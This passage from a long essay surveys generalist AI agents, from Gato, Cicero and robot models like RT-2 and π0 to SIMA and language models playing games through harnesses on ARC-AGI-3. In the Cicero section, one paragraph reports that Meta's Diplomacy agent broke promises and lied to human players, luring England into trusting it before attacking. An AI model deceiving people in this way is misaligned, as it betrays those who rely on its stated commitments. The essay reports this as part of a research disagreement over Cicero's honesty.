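The best answer to the comparison with a console would be that the tasks in Gato helped one another. In the Atari results, however, the network trained only on Atari beat the average human in 44 games, and Gato did so in 23. This contradicts a commenter in the thread about Reed and colleagues' paper who was impressed that adding tasks did not reduce performance on earlier ones. In the held-out tests, the advantage from training on many tasks looked small to a commenter on *DeepMind’s generalist AI, Gato*,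 and there was no advantage in Boxing.

Defenders could reply that a larger network might close the gap, and that Boxing was only one game. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer gives a better sample. Training it on 41 Atari games helped with five others, so transfer between Atari games is possible.

This reply supports the claim of transfer between similar games, but not the broader claim. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer had no text, photographs or robots in its training data, so it can't show that these help with Atari. The critics were right that Gato had demonstrated a wide range of tasks but reliable benefits only between closely related ones. They had less reason to conclude that broader transfer would never appear, because one held-out Atari game is too little evidence for that either.

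### Extrapolating from three sizes

De Freitas's argument depended on performance continuing to improve as models got larger, but Gato's evidence for this came from networks of only three sizes. The table uses invented scores to show how little three points can establish. Two curves are fitted to the same scores. One is a straight line (with size on a logarithmic scale), and the other levels off at 80.

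| Weights | Invented score | Straight line | Curve that levels off at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 million | 45 | 45.3 | 44.9 |
| 364 million | 55 | 54.4 | 55.1 |
| 1.18 billion | 61 | 61.4 | 60.9 |
| 118 billion | Unknown | 88.8 | 73.3 |

Both curves are within one point of all three scores, so the scores give little reason to prefer either. But for a network a hundred times larger than Gato, the curves differ by more than 15 points.

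The expectation that a larger Gato would keep improving also rested on language models, which had improved steadily over a much wider range of sizes than the three tested for Gato. Gato used the same design and a similar loss, so continued improvement was a reasonable bet. But Gato's curve covered only the training tasks, so even if it had continued perfectly, the result might have been only a network that played about as well as the experts it learned from.

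Money was not the immediate obstacle to training a larger Gato. A commenter in the thread about Reed and colleagues' paper estimated that Gato's training run would cost about $49,000 at public prices (256 chips for 96 hours, at $2 per chip-hour). PaLM's would cost more than $11 million, and that budget could train a Gato about 106 times as large. The multiple is plausible because most of the extra budget could go into size. Gato had trained on some 444 tokens per weight, while DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study of language models had found that about 20 was the best use of a given amount of computing.

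Even so, a network of 125 billion weights would need about 2.5 trillion tokens by that rule, nearly five times what Gato used. With the same mixture of data, more than 2 trillion of them would be recordings of play. Repeating the existing recordings would supply some of those tokens but no new tasks. Adding tasks would require training more specialists or collecting more demonstrations, whereas the web already held far more text than Gato had used.

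## 2022–2024: language models given the means to act

From 2022 onwards, several groups started with a model already trained on text, or on text and images, and gave it a way to act, instead of training a larger Gato from scratch. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) explain in *RT-2* that this appeals to roboticists because the best such models learn from billions of tokens and images from the web, and nobody is likely to collect that much robot data soon. A pretrained model can already recognise a strawberry in a picture, so the robot data mainly has to teach it how to move the arm.

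### Cicero: a language model with a separate planner

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs, and then all move at once. They are free to break their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, an agent from Meta that negotiates in ordinary English.

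In two-player contests, AlphaZero's method of learning only from games against itself can lead to a strategy that no opponent beats on average. The method works badly in games with allies, because an agent that has played only with copies of itself may develop habits that human players can't understand. For this reason, an earlier Meta agent that was superhuman in two-player Diplomacy did poorly with several human players.

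Cicero's language model has 2.7 billion weights. Bakhtin and colleagues took a model pretrained on internet text and fine-tuned it on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 human games. A model that only copied those messages would sound like a Diplomacy player, but its messages would not serve any plan. The team therefore trained it to write messages that fit an "intent", a list of moves for Cicero and the player it is writing to:

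1. They trained a network to predict two players' moves from their conversation, using only cases where the players seemed to be telling the truth.
2. This network labelled each message in the data with the moves it implied.
3. The language model learned to predict each message from its label, the earlier conversation and the state of the board.
4. During play, the planner supplied the moves in place of the labels.

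For example, if the plan is to enter Bulgaria with the other player's help, the model might write, "Could you support me into BUL in return?" Experts judged messages from 126 game situations and found that 93% fitted Cicero's plan when the model was given both the board and an intent, compared with 76% when it was given neither.

The planner has to predict what the other players will do. It weighs what a person would probably do after such a conversation against what would benefit that player. In each round of the calculation, the probability of a move a is proportional to

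h(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

Here h(a) is the probability from a model that copies human play, Q(a) is the value of the move to the player making it, and λ sets how closely the prediction follows the human data. In an invented example, England has promised to withdraw a fleet. h is 90% for withdrawing and 10% for attacking, while Q is 0.3 for withdrawing and 0.5 for attacking. With λ = 1, the predicted probability of withdrawal is 88%, so the planner acts largely as if England will keep its promise. With λ = 0.1, that probability is only 55%.

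The planner repeats this for many rounds, because each player's best move depends on the others' moves. It then picks the move for Cicero that does best against the predictions, with a small preference for moves that fit Cicero's messages. The planner recalculates after every new message. Before Cicero sends a message, filters reject it if it is nonsense, contradicts the plan, or would weaken Cicero's position.

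Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. Seven equally good players would each average about 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. No in-game message suggested that anyone thought they were playing with an AI.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a study of Cicero's games with people, points out that the original results left open whether language or strategy explained Cicero's success. According to *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), the study found that the success came mainly from strategy.

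Researchers also disagree about Cicero's honesty. Bakhtin and colleagues describe its messages as largely honest, but *AI Deception* (2023) found broken promises and lies in the game records. In one game, Cicero played France and plotted with Germany against England. Once England believed Cicero was protecting the North Sea, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack. Tying messages to the current plan doesn't prevent the planner from changing it later.

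Cicero was the first system to negotiate in English and play Diplomacy at a human level, but it combined several networks built for one game, and its language model did not choose the moves.

### PaLM-E: pictures among the words

Cicero's language model received the board as text, but a robot needs to work from camera images. *PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) adapted Google's language model PaLM to accept them. As in Gato, an image network converts each picture into vectors, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The program inserts these vectors where the picture belongs in the sentence, and the language model processes them like words. Other sensor readings, such as the positions of objects, can enter in the same way, without the rounding into numbered bins that Gato used.

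PaLM-E outputs only text. If a person says, "I spilled my drink, can you bring me something to clean it up?", PaLM-E writes a plan one step at a time: find a sponge, pick it up, bring it to the user, put it down. A separate, much smaller network called RT-1 turns each step into arm movements. PaLM-E receives a new picture after each step, so it can change the plan if something goes wrong. The plan can only use skills that RT-1 already has.

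Driess and colleagues trained PaLM-E on a mixture in which 8.9% of the data came from three robot settings and nearly all the rest was images with text from the web. To test whether the mixture helped, they gave the model only 320 examples of each of two planning tasks with simulated blocks. In one task, it had to work out which block to remove before it could grasp another. A version trained only on the simulated-block data succeeded 30.6% and 32.9% of the time on the two tasks, while the version trained on the full mixture succeeded 74.1% and 74.6% of the time.

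This is much stronger evidence of transfer than anything in Gato's results, but the mixture added both web data and data from other robots, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The benefit also depended on having few examples. With the full set of training scenes, the version trained on one setting reached 96.0% and 93.4%, which left little room for improvement. With 320 examples, a different image network that represented the scene as separate three-dimensional objects did even better than the mixture, at 82.5% and 76.2%, without any large-scale web data.

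Another test required PaLM-E to judge from a picture whether a robot had completed a step. Driess and colleagues scored it with F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. A network trained from scratch on the robot's data scored 0.54. Starting from pretrained language and image networks raised this to 0.91, and also training on the full mixture of tasks left it at 0.91.

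Training a language model on new data can also weaken abilities it already has, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Driess and colleagues measured this by giving 21 language tests to PaLM and to the PaLM-E models built from it. In four of the tests, the model writes an answer, for example to a trivia question, while the other 17 involve tasks such as choosing the right ending for a story.

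| Weights in the language model | Writing answers: PaLM | Writing answers: PaLM-E | Other tests: PaLM | Other tests: PaLM-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 32.4 | 4.1 | 64.7 | 55.0 |
| 62 billion | 47.8 | 18.4 | 72.3 | 69.2 |
| 540 billion | 53.8 | 51.7 | 78.2 | 78.5 |

The smallest model lost 87% of its score on the writing tests, the middle one 62% and the largest 4%. The largest model therefore learned to plan for robots while still writing almost as well as before. It had 562 billion weights in total, more than 470 times as many as Gato.

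Smaller models could also avoid forgetting if the language model's weights were frozen. Driess and colleagues did this and trained only the part that converts images into vectors, which leaves the model's ability with text unchanged. The frozen version sometimes had difficulty with robot tasks, but it scored 0.91 at detecting failures, against 0.77 for the version with all weights trained.

### RT-2: movements written as numbers

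PaLM-E had learned a great deal about objects, but the network that moved the arm had not. Brohan and colleagues combined the two roles by training vision-language models to output the arm's movements directly. They built one version of the resulting model, RT-2, from a 12-billion-weight PaLM-E model and another from PaLI-X, a 55-billion-weight Google model that answers questions about images.

They wrote each action as a string of eight whole numbers, such as "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". The first indicates whether to end the task. The next three specify the robot hand's movement along three axes, the three after that specify its rotation, and the last specifies the gripper setting. Each number after the first identifies one of 256 equal bins that divide the range of possible values. If the hand could move up to 10 cm either way in one step, each bin would be about 0.8 mm wide, so 128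 would mean almost no movement and 136 would mean a movement of about 6.6 mm.

RT-2 represented robot actions with tokens its language models already had. PaLI-X had a token for every whole number up to 1,000. PaLM-E had no such tokens, so Brohan and colleagues reused the 256 tokens that appeared least often in text. Each robot task was posed as a question about a picture, such as what action the robot should take to pick up a can. For robot tasks, the program allowed only valid action tokens in the answer. Otherwise the model could answer in words. RT-2 needed no new layers, and the same weights produced both text and movements.

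The robot data came from 13 robots that had worked in an office kitchen for 17 months. Brohan and colleagues trained on this data together with the original web data, a method they call co-fine-tuning. Robot data made up about half of the training mixture for PaLI-X and two-thirds for PaLM-E.

They compared RT-2 with RT-1 and other robot models trained on the same robot data. VC-1 starts from pretrained image features. MOO uses a vision-language model only to mark the relevant object in the picture, and a smaller network then moves the arm. The table gives success rates in percent:

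| Model | Familiar tasks | New objects, easy | New objects, hard | Average for new objects, backgrounds and places | New kinds of instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC-1 | 63 | 34 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| RT-1 | 92 | 31 | 43 | 32 | 17 |
| MOO | 75 | 58 | 48 | 35 | Not tested |
| RT-2 from PaLM-E | 93 | 84 | 76 | 62 | 40 |
| RT-2 from PaLI-X | 91 | 70 | 62 | 62 | 60 |

On familiar tasks, RT-2 was no better than RT-1, which has only 35 million weights, but it did better when something was new. The last column covers instructions that depend on knowledge absent from the robot data, such as moving an apple to the number 3, moving a can to the person with glasses, or following a command in Spanish. RT-2 still failed most tasks that involved arithmetic, such as moving a banana near "the sum of two plus one".

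RT-2 is also hundreds of times larger than RT-1, but what it had already learned from the web mattered much more than its size alone. Brohan and colleagues tested this with a version of PaLI-X that had 5 billion weights. Trained from scratch on the robot data, it averaged 9% on new objects, backgrounds and places, well below the much smaller RT-1. When it started from pretrained weights, it averaged 42%.

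Keeping web data in the mixture raised the small model's average only from 42% to 44%, but raised the average of the model with 55 billion weights from 52% to 62%. Brohan and colleagues suggest that the web data kept the model from forgetting concepts it had learned earlier, though they inferred this from robot tasks, not from language tests like those for PaLM-E.

By the three measures of generality, RT-2 widened the range of instructions and objects that a robot could handle, but its web knowledge didn't add any physical skills. It could carry a can to an unfamiliar picture because it had been trained to carry cans, but it did badly at wiping with a towel, folding one, or grasping an object by its handle. In another setting, it correctly went to a pen it had been told to push, but the pen rolled off the table.

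### From number tokens to smooth movement

RT-2 was also slow. The largest version chose one to three actions per second and had to run on specialised chips in a data centre. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a smaller, open model with 7 billion weights, built on the language model Llama 2 and trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations. Its success rate across 29 tasks was 16.5 percentage points higher than that of RT-2-X, a version of RT-2 with 55 billion weights trained on data from many robots. RT-2-X did better on tasks that needed concepts from the web. The OpenVLA team expected this, because RT-2-X had more web pretraining and its later training still included web data, while OpenVLA's used only robot data.

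OpenVLA still writes each action as seven number tokens. On a powerful consumer graphics card, it produces about six actions, or 42 tokens, per second. Some two-armed robots need 50 actions per second, which would take 350 tokens per second for one arm alone. Rounding each movement to one of 256 values also limits precision.

*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) replaces OpenVLA's final layer with a small network that outputs continuous values. According to *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), this version also predicts several future actions at a time and computes their parts in parallel.

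*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) had already combined continuous values with groups of actions. The model, from the company Physical Intelligence, joins a pretrained vision-language model of 3 billion weights to an "action expert" of 300 million. The expert produces 50 actions together by flow matching, which starts with random numbers and gradually turns them into movements.

In training, the program mixes a recorded group of actions A with random noise ε:

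A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded movement. The network sees the mixture, the camera images and the instruction, and learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the movement. (The paper prints this difference with the opposite sign, which doesn't fit its own rule for generating actions.) To act, the program draws fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in ten steps:

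new A = old A + 0.1 × predicted direction

If one motor's recorded command is 0.6 and its noise value is −0.4, the direction is 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1. Each of the ten steps adds 0.1, moving the value from −0.4 to 0.6. The model does this calculation for all the motors and all 50 actions at once. At 50 actions per second, ten passes through the small expert produce one second of movement, and the large model processes the images and instruction only once.

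Black and colleagues trained π0 on over 10,000 hours of robot data, including their own recordings of 68 tasks on seven types of robot. They then fine-tuned it on carefully chosen demonstrations of difficult jobs such as folding laundry, which RT-2 could not do. The new skill came from new demonstrations, as RT-2's limits would suggest. The gain in speed also meant sharing fewer weights between words and movements. RT-2 used all of its weights for both, while π0 processes actions with a separate set.

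More recent robot models follow a similar design. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) joins Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model with about 4 billion weights, to an action network that also uses flow matching. It trains the combined model first on an open collection of robot data, then adds image captions, questions about pictures and pointing tasks during fine-tuning. It reports that most current robot models build on vision-language models with 2 to 4 billion weights, far smaller than the largest RT-2.

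### SIMA: several games, one keyboard and mouse

Video games let researchers train an agent in very different worlds without building a robot for each one. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes SIMA, a DeepMind agent that follows written instructions in commercial games and research environments. The games include the space game No Man's Sky, the Viking survival game Valheim, and Goat Simulator 3, in which the player controls a destructive goat.

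SIMA receives the screen and an instruction such as "go to your ship", and outputs keyboard and mouse actions. It has no access to the score or any data from inside the game, and the game doesn't pause while it computes an action. Because people play through the same interface, the team could train SIMA by behaviour cloning on human play. In some recordings, one player told another what to do, while in others, people played freely and annotators added instructions afterwards. Most instructions took less than about ten seconds to carry out.

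SIMA is less closely related to language models than RT-2 is. Its main pretrained parts are a network that matches images with text and another that predicts video. The parts that combine their outputs with the instruction and choose actions were trained from scratch. To follow instructions more closely, SIMA scores possible actions with and without the instruction, then amplifies the difference.

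Abi Raad and colleagues compared SIMA with agents trained on only one environment each. They used 1,485 tasks across seven environments, four of them commercial games. SIMA did better in all seven, by 67% on average. This figure is relative, so if a single-environment agent succeeded at 30% of its tasks, a 67% improvement would mean about 50%.

Gato's Atari games had produced the opposite result. SIMA's environments have more in common than those games do. All show a three-dimensional world from the player's viewpoint, and in most games the left mouse button grabs or uses things. IMPALA had shown the same contrast between 3D worlds and Atari. SIMA's single-environment agents were also a fairly weak comparison, because they had learned by copying a limited set of human recordings rather than highly practised specialists.

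The team also trained agents on all the environments but one and tested them zero-shot on the one left out. In Goat Simulator 3, the agent that hadn't trained on the game did about as well as one that had, although the team had relatively little data from the game to train the second agent. Agents new to a game tended to be better at common skills such as walking downhill, while agents trained on it were better at actions specific to that game. The test was less strict in most of the other environments because SIMA's pretrained vision components might already have been trained on images from the environment left out.

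Pretraining helped SIMA overall, but the benefit was statistically clear in only four of the seven environments. On a set of No Man's Sky tasks, SIMA succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 11% for a version that received no instructions and 60% for experienced human players. The strict judges failed some people for opening an unnecessary menu before following the instruction. SIMA could not reply in words, but its successor in *SIMA 2* (2025) can converse as well as act.

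## 2023–2026: general-purpose language models playing games through added software

RT-2, π0 and SIMA all required researchers to collect recordings of actions and train on them. From 2023, other researchers avoided this work by leaving a general language model's weights unchanged and writing a harness, software that shows the model the game and carries out the moves it chooses.

### One turn of play

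A turn usually runs like this:

1. The harness captures the state of the game as a screenshot, as text, or as both.
2. It puts this observation into a prompt, together with the model's notes and a record of recent turns.
3. The model writes some reasoning and ends with a tool call, a line in a fixed format that ordinary software can execute, such as "press up three times".
4. The harness presses the buttons and captures the result.
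5. The model updates its notes. If the record has grown too long for the context window, the harness cuts or summarises it.

The model only produces text, as it would in a conversation. Because its weights stay fixed, anything it learns about the game has to be kept in the notes or the record. If it finds that a door is locked, and neither the notes nor the record mentions this an hour later, it will probably try the door again. A written note can last for weeks, whereas Gato's context window held only a few seconds of Atari.

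How well a model plays therefore depends both on how well it reasons and on what the harness lets it see, remember and do. The effects of the two are hard to separate.

### Voyager and Cradle

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) connected GPT-4 to Minecraft through software that described the surroundings and inventory in text, without screen images. GPT-4 replied with short programs rather than key presses, building them from existing bot commands such as walking to a place or digging up a block. When a program failed, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again. Given separate prompts, GPT-4 also judged whether each task was complete and proposed the next one. Programs that passed this check went into a skill library, where later programs could call them.

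Voyager found 3.3 times as many kinds of item as earlier harnesses that also used GPT-4. Wang and colleagues also tested the weaker GPT-3.5 as the program writer in the same harness, and Voyager found 5.7 times as many kinds of item with GPT-4 as with GPT-3.5. So even in this early system, changing either the model or the harness made a large difference.

Few games come with a library of bot commands. *Cradle* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) took screenshots as input and controlled the keyboard and mouse, as SIMA did. For each move, the harness used several prompts to have GPT-4o describe the screen, judge whether the last action had worked, choose a task, find or write a suitable skill, and plan. Cradle completed missions of about 40 minutes in the western game Red Dead Redemption 2, although the harness paused the game while it waited for the model's responses.

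### Pokémon

The early Pokémon games suit a slow model because almost nothing happens until the player presses a button. In February 2025, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet images of the screen, a basic memory, and functions for pressing buttons and moving around. It beat three of the eight gym leaders in Pokémon Red, whereas the older Claude 3 Sonnet had failed to leave the house where the game begins.

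Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue that May, using a harness built by Joel Zhang, an independent developer. According to Google's report on the model, the first complete run took 813 hours and a second, with an improved harness, took about half as long. Gemini had trouble reading the Game Boy's screen, so the harness copied facts from the game's memory into the prompt as text. The harness also kept a map of the places Gemini had explored and provided two more copies of Gemini as helpers, one instructed to find routes and the other to solve boulder puzzles. Gemini tended to repeat its earlier actions once its context grew past about 100,000 tokens, although its context window could hold a million.

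Gemini's harness gave it more help than Claude's did, so the two runs don't show which model played better. They also don't show how much the models reasoned and how much they recalled, because the web is full of Pokémon guides. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), but it did badly on simple puzzle games that nobody had explained to it.

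### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

Those puzzle games come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, and they apply his emphasis on speed of learning. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 games, of which 25 are public, 55 are "semi-private" and used to test commercial models, and 55 are fully private and used for a contest. Each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and chooses from at most seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. The game changes only when the player acts. It contains no words or numbers, and the player is not told the rules or the goal.

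The score depends on how many actions the player needs on first meeting the game. Thinking, writing notes and running programs are free. For each level, with h as the human baseline and a as the agent's number of actions,

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

The baseline comes from ten members of the public who tried the game without preparation. ARC Prize ranks those who finished the level by number of actions and uses the count of the person just past the middle, for example the third of four. If that person needed 10 actions and the agent needed 20, the agent scores (10/20)², or 25%. The paper gives the example of an agent that takes 100 actions and scores 1%, but in official tests this agent would score zero because ARC Prize stops a run at five times the human median.

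Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, level 1 has a weight of 1 and level 5 has a weight of 5. In this invented game, the agent gets stuck on level 4:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 15 | 30 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 20 | 64% |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | Not finished | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | Not reached | 0% |

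The game's score is (1 × 100 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 64) / 15, or 22.8%. An agent that completes only these three levels can score at most 6/15, or 40%, however efficiently it plays. The final result is the average of the scores for all games.

Two details affect how to read the results. Squaring makes weak play look weaker. An agent that finished every level with 3.6 times the baseline's actions would score about 8%, and one that needed 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games also means only that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. An average person would not score 100%. (The paper contradicts itself on the most a single level can earn: its text gives 115%, but its formula squares the 1.15 and allows 132%.)

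### From 0.5% to 62.7%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best score was 0.51%, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. The ARC-AGI-3 paper gives it as 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. A common early failure was mistaking the game for a known one. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize describes models that decided they were playing Battleships or Pac-Man and could not abandon the idea. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports on ARC Prize's study of 160 runs by two later models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which both still scored below 1%.

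Progress was slow until the summer. On June 30 the best verified score was 1.5%, as sethkarten, in *Continual Harness*, notes. It then rose quickly. The table combines ARC Prize's verified scores on the semi-private games with figures from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, an account of the results that ARC Prize released on December 4:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
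|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two columns. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. ARC Prize also lists 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon in November.

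The harness also changes which model comes first. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness but trails it slightly in the adapter.

Scores on static puzzles predicted these results poorly. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in which the solver works out a rule from a few finished examples, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% and Opus 5 scored 90.4%. But Opus 5 scored almost four times as high as GPT-5.6 in the games, where a player has to find its own evidence. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed this to stronger logical reasoning, and that Opus 5 translated some games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections.

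ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra reduced unfamiliar games to logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking them. It used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. In the standard harness, raising its reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7% and cut the cost of its runs from $48,090 to $26,098, because it made better moves and needed fewer turns.

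The benchmark counts actions but not cost, which makes the models look better than they would if it counted both. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $20 a game, including a fee for each session and $5 for each game they solved.

### What the memory settings changed

OpenAI had started the argument about harnesses in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI pointed to two features of the official test. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past actions but not the plan behind them. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026).

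A player might press a key to test whether it rotates a blue shape, and find that the shape doesn't move but a door opens elsewhere. If the player remembers the purpose of the test, they can rule out that idea and try another. But if they have only a record containing "pressed key 3", they have to work out again what the key press was for and may repeat it, which lowers the score on ARC-AGI-3 each time.

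OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning kept and its old messages summarised. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. The 13.3% matches Sol's score on the public games, which suggests that the rerun used those games. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes them as materially easier than the semi-private games, so the 38.3% should not be compared with Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private games.

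In September, ARC Prize made the comparison on the harder games with GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. There should be little hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting, so much of the gain may have come from the adapter's fuller record of the game, and less from saved reasoning than the usual description suggests.

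### Schema: writing the rules as a program

The adapter stores the model's earlier output. Schema, a harness by Zeng and colleagues, also sets the steps the model must follow. The model first has to identify which grid cells form an object and which properties of that object matter. It then writes the game's rules as a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state.

In an invented example, a model might, after six moves, write a program in which the right key moves the red square one cell to the right unless a grey cell blocks it. The harness can run this program on all six recorded moves and compare the predicted grids with the real ones. If the program fails on the fourth move, where the square jumped two cells, perhaps because it was on a yellow cell, the model has to revise it. Once the program reproduces the whole record, the model can use it to search for a route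 to the suspected goal, simulating a thousand moves without using any actions in the real game.

MuZero also planned using rules it had learned, but it stored them in a network's weights after long practice, whereas Schema writes them as readable code during a single game. A smaller amount of code can also help. In a talk hosted by Snorkel AI (2026), Carter Wendelken of Google DeepMind compared full simulators of this kind with AutoHarness, in which the language model still decides the strategy and writes only enough code to stop itself from making illegal moves.

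With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.33% in the official harness. A combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached 99%. These scores are somewhat inflated, because Zeng and colleagues used a stronger model or setting to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. But the reruns can hardly account for an 82-point rise, and the weights did not change.

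Simpler tools have produced similar claims. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% when given a text log of the game and ordinary commands for searching the log and running scripts. ARC Prize's contest provides similar evidence from systems with much smaller resources. ARC Prize reports that its first interim award went to a small open model that played by writing and running Python. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a later entry that used an open model compressed to run on one graphics card. The entry tested its ideas with short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, and Tufa Labs won the final contest with 72.56%. Both scores are higher than GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness, but these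 teams had built their systems for this one benchmark.

### Does the score belong to the model or the harness?

ARC Prize originally held that official scores should involve no harness. It regards general intelligence as the ability to deal with problems that nobody prepared the system for, and a specially built harness contains its designers' preparation. Its best evidence is an experiment from before the launch, in which researchers at Duke University built a harness while looking at three of the public games and ARC Prize then tried it on the others. In a variant of one game, the harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% with and without it.

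A later study found similar results when models designed the harnesses. According to EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games* (2026), the improved harnesses raised scores by an average of 2.80 points in games not used during development. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 1.44 points to a gain of 7.35, so the true effect could be zero.

But every model needs a harness to play. Even in March, ARC Prize's software supplied a prompt, sent the model the grid and carried its last reply into the next turn. According to The Decoder, OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model, and ARC Prize responds that one standard setup, without provider-specific settings, keeps the comparison fair. A standard setup can still favor models that reason in their visible replies, because a model that reasons in a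 hidden channel loses that reasoning before the next turn unless it copies it into its reply.

The human baseline also supports OpenAI's position. ARC Prize's testers remembered their plans between moves, and they would surely have needed more actions if they had been left with only a list of keys after each one. If 100% represents human performance with memory intact, giving the model a working memory makes the comparison fairer. This argument justifies the adapter much better than it justifies Schema or a searchable log, because the testers had no perfect transcript of the game and couldn't run a program to try out a thousand moves.

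Constantin is right that the popular comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% changes the harness and the model at once. The headline claim that Astra's score came from the harness "not the model" goes too far in the other direction. Putting the results side by side makes this clear:

| Model | Official or standard harness | Reasoning kept, old messages compressed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
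| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Sol had much the same kind of help as Astra and played easier games, but still scored more than 60 points lower. In the standard harness, scores on the semi-private games rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months, and changes in memory settings don't explain the rise. Most of the gap between Astra and Sol comes from the model, although the harness accounts for most of the difference between Astra's own two scores.

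Developers may also have trained their newer models on games that resemble ARC-AGI-3, and neither side's figures rule this out. The ARC-AGI-3 paper suggests that something like this happened with the earlier ARC puzzles, because Gemini 3 used their colour code in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it. The semi-private games differ from the public ones by design, which makes such training less useful but not worthless.

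Techniques that start in harnesses can also become part of the models. The paper predicts that this will happen to the best ones, and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1. In July, Schema had to make models write down a game's rules, but by September GPT-6 Astra was turning games into symbolic rules without being made to.

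The most useful distinction for judging generality is whether a harness contains knowledge of the task. The adapter contains none and would work the same way for a long coding job, so it seems fair to count the 99.9% as something this set of weights can do. The Duke harness did not transfer even to other games in the same collection, and its best score reflects its designers' work as well as the model's ability.

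### Portal, one pause at a time

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are small, two-dimensional and turn-based. Days after GPT-6 Astra's release, an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had it play Portal, a 3D puzzle game in which the player shoots linked holes into walls and floors and travels through them. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, Astra finished the game in about 24 hours, using 3,336 tool calls. The run would have cost $571.18 at OpenAI's prices, but CozyBlaze's subscription covered it.

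The harness froze Portal while Astra computed its next inputs, and supplied screenshots and information about the player's position. Astra returned a sequence of inputs, and the harness ran the game just long enough to carry them out. With the pauses removed, the video lasts about two hours, so the game was frozen for roughly 22 of the 24 hours.

This is a considerable feat for a model not built to play games. Portal requires a player to picture where a jump through one hole will lead, and small errors in aim can ruin a correct plan. But Astra was under no time pressure, and the position data meant it relied less on the picture to judge where it stood. Gemini had needed similar help in Pokémon. Portal dates from 2007 and has many written guides, so Astra may have known some of the solutions. CozyBlaze says the run shouldn't count as a benchmark.

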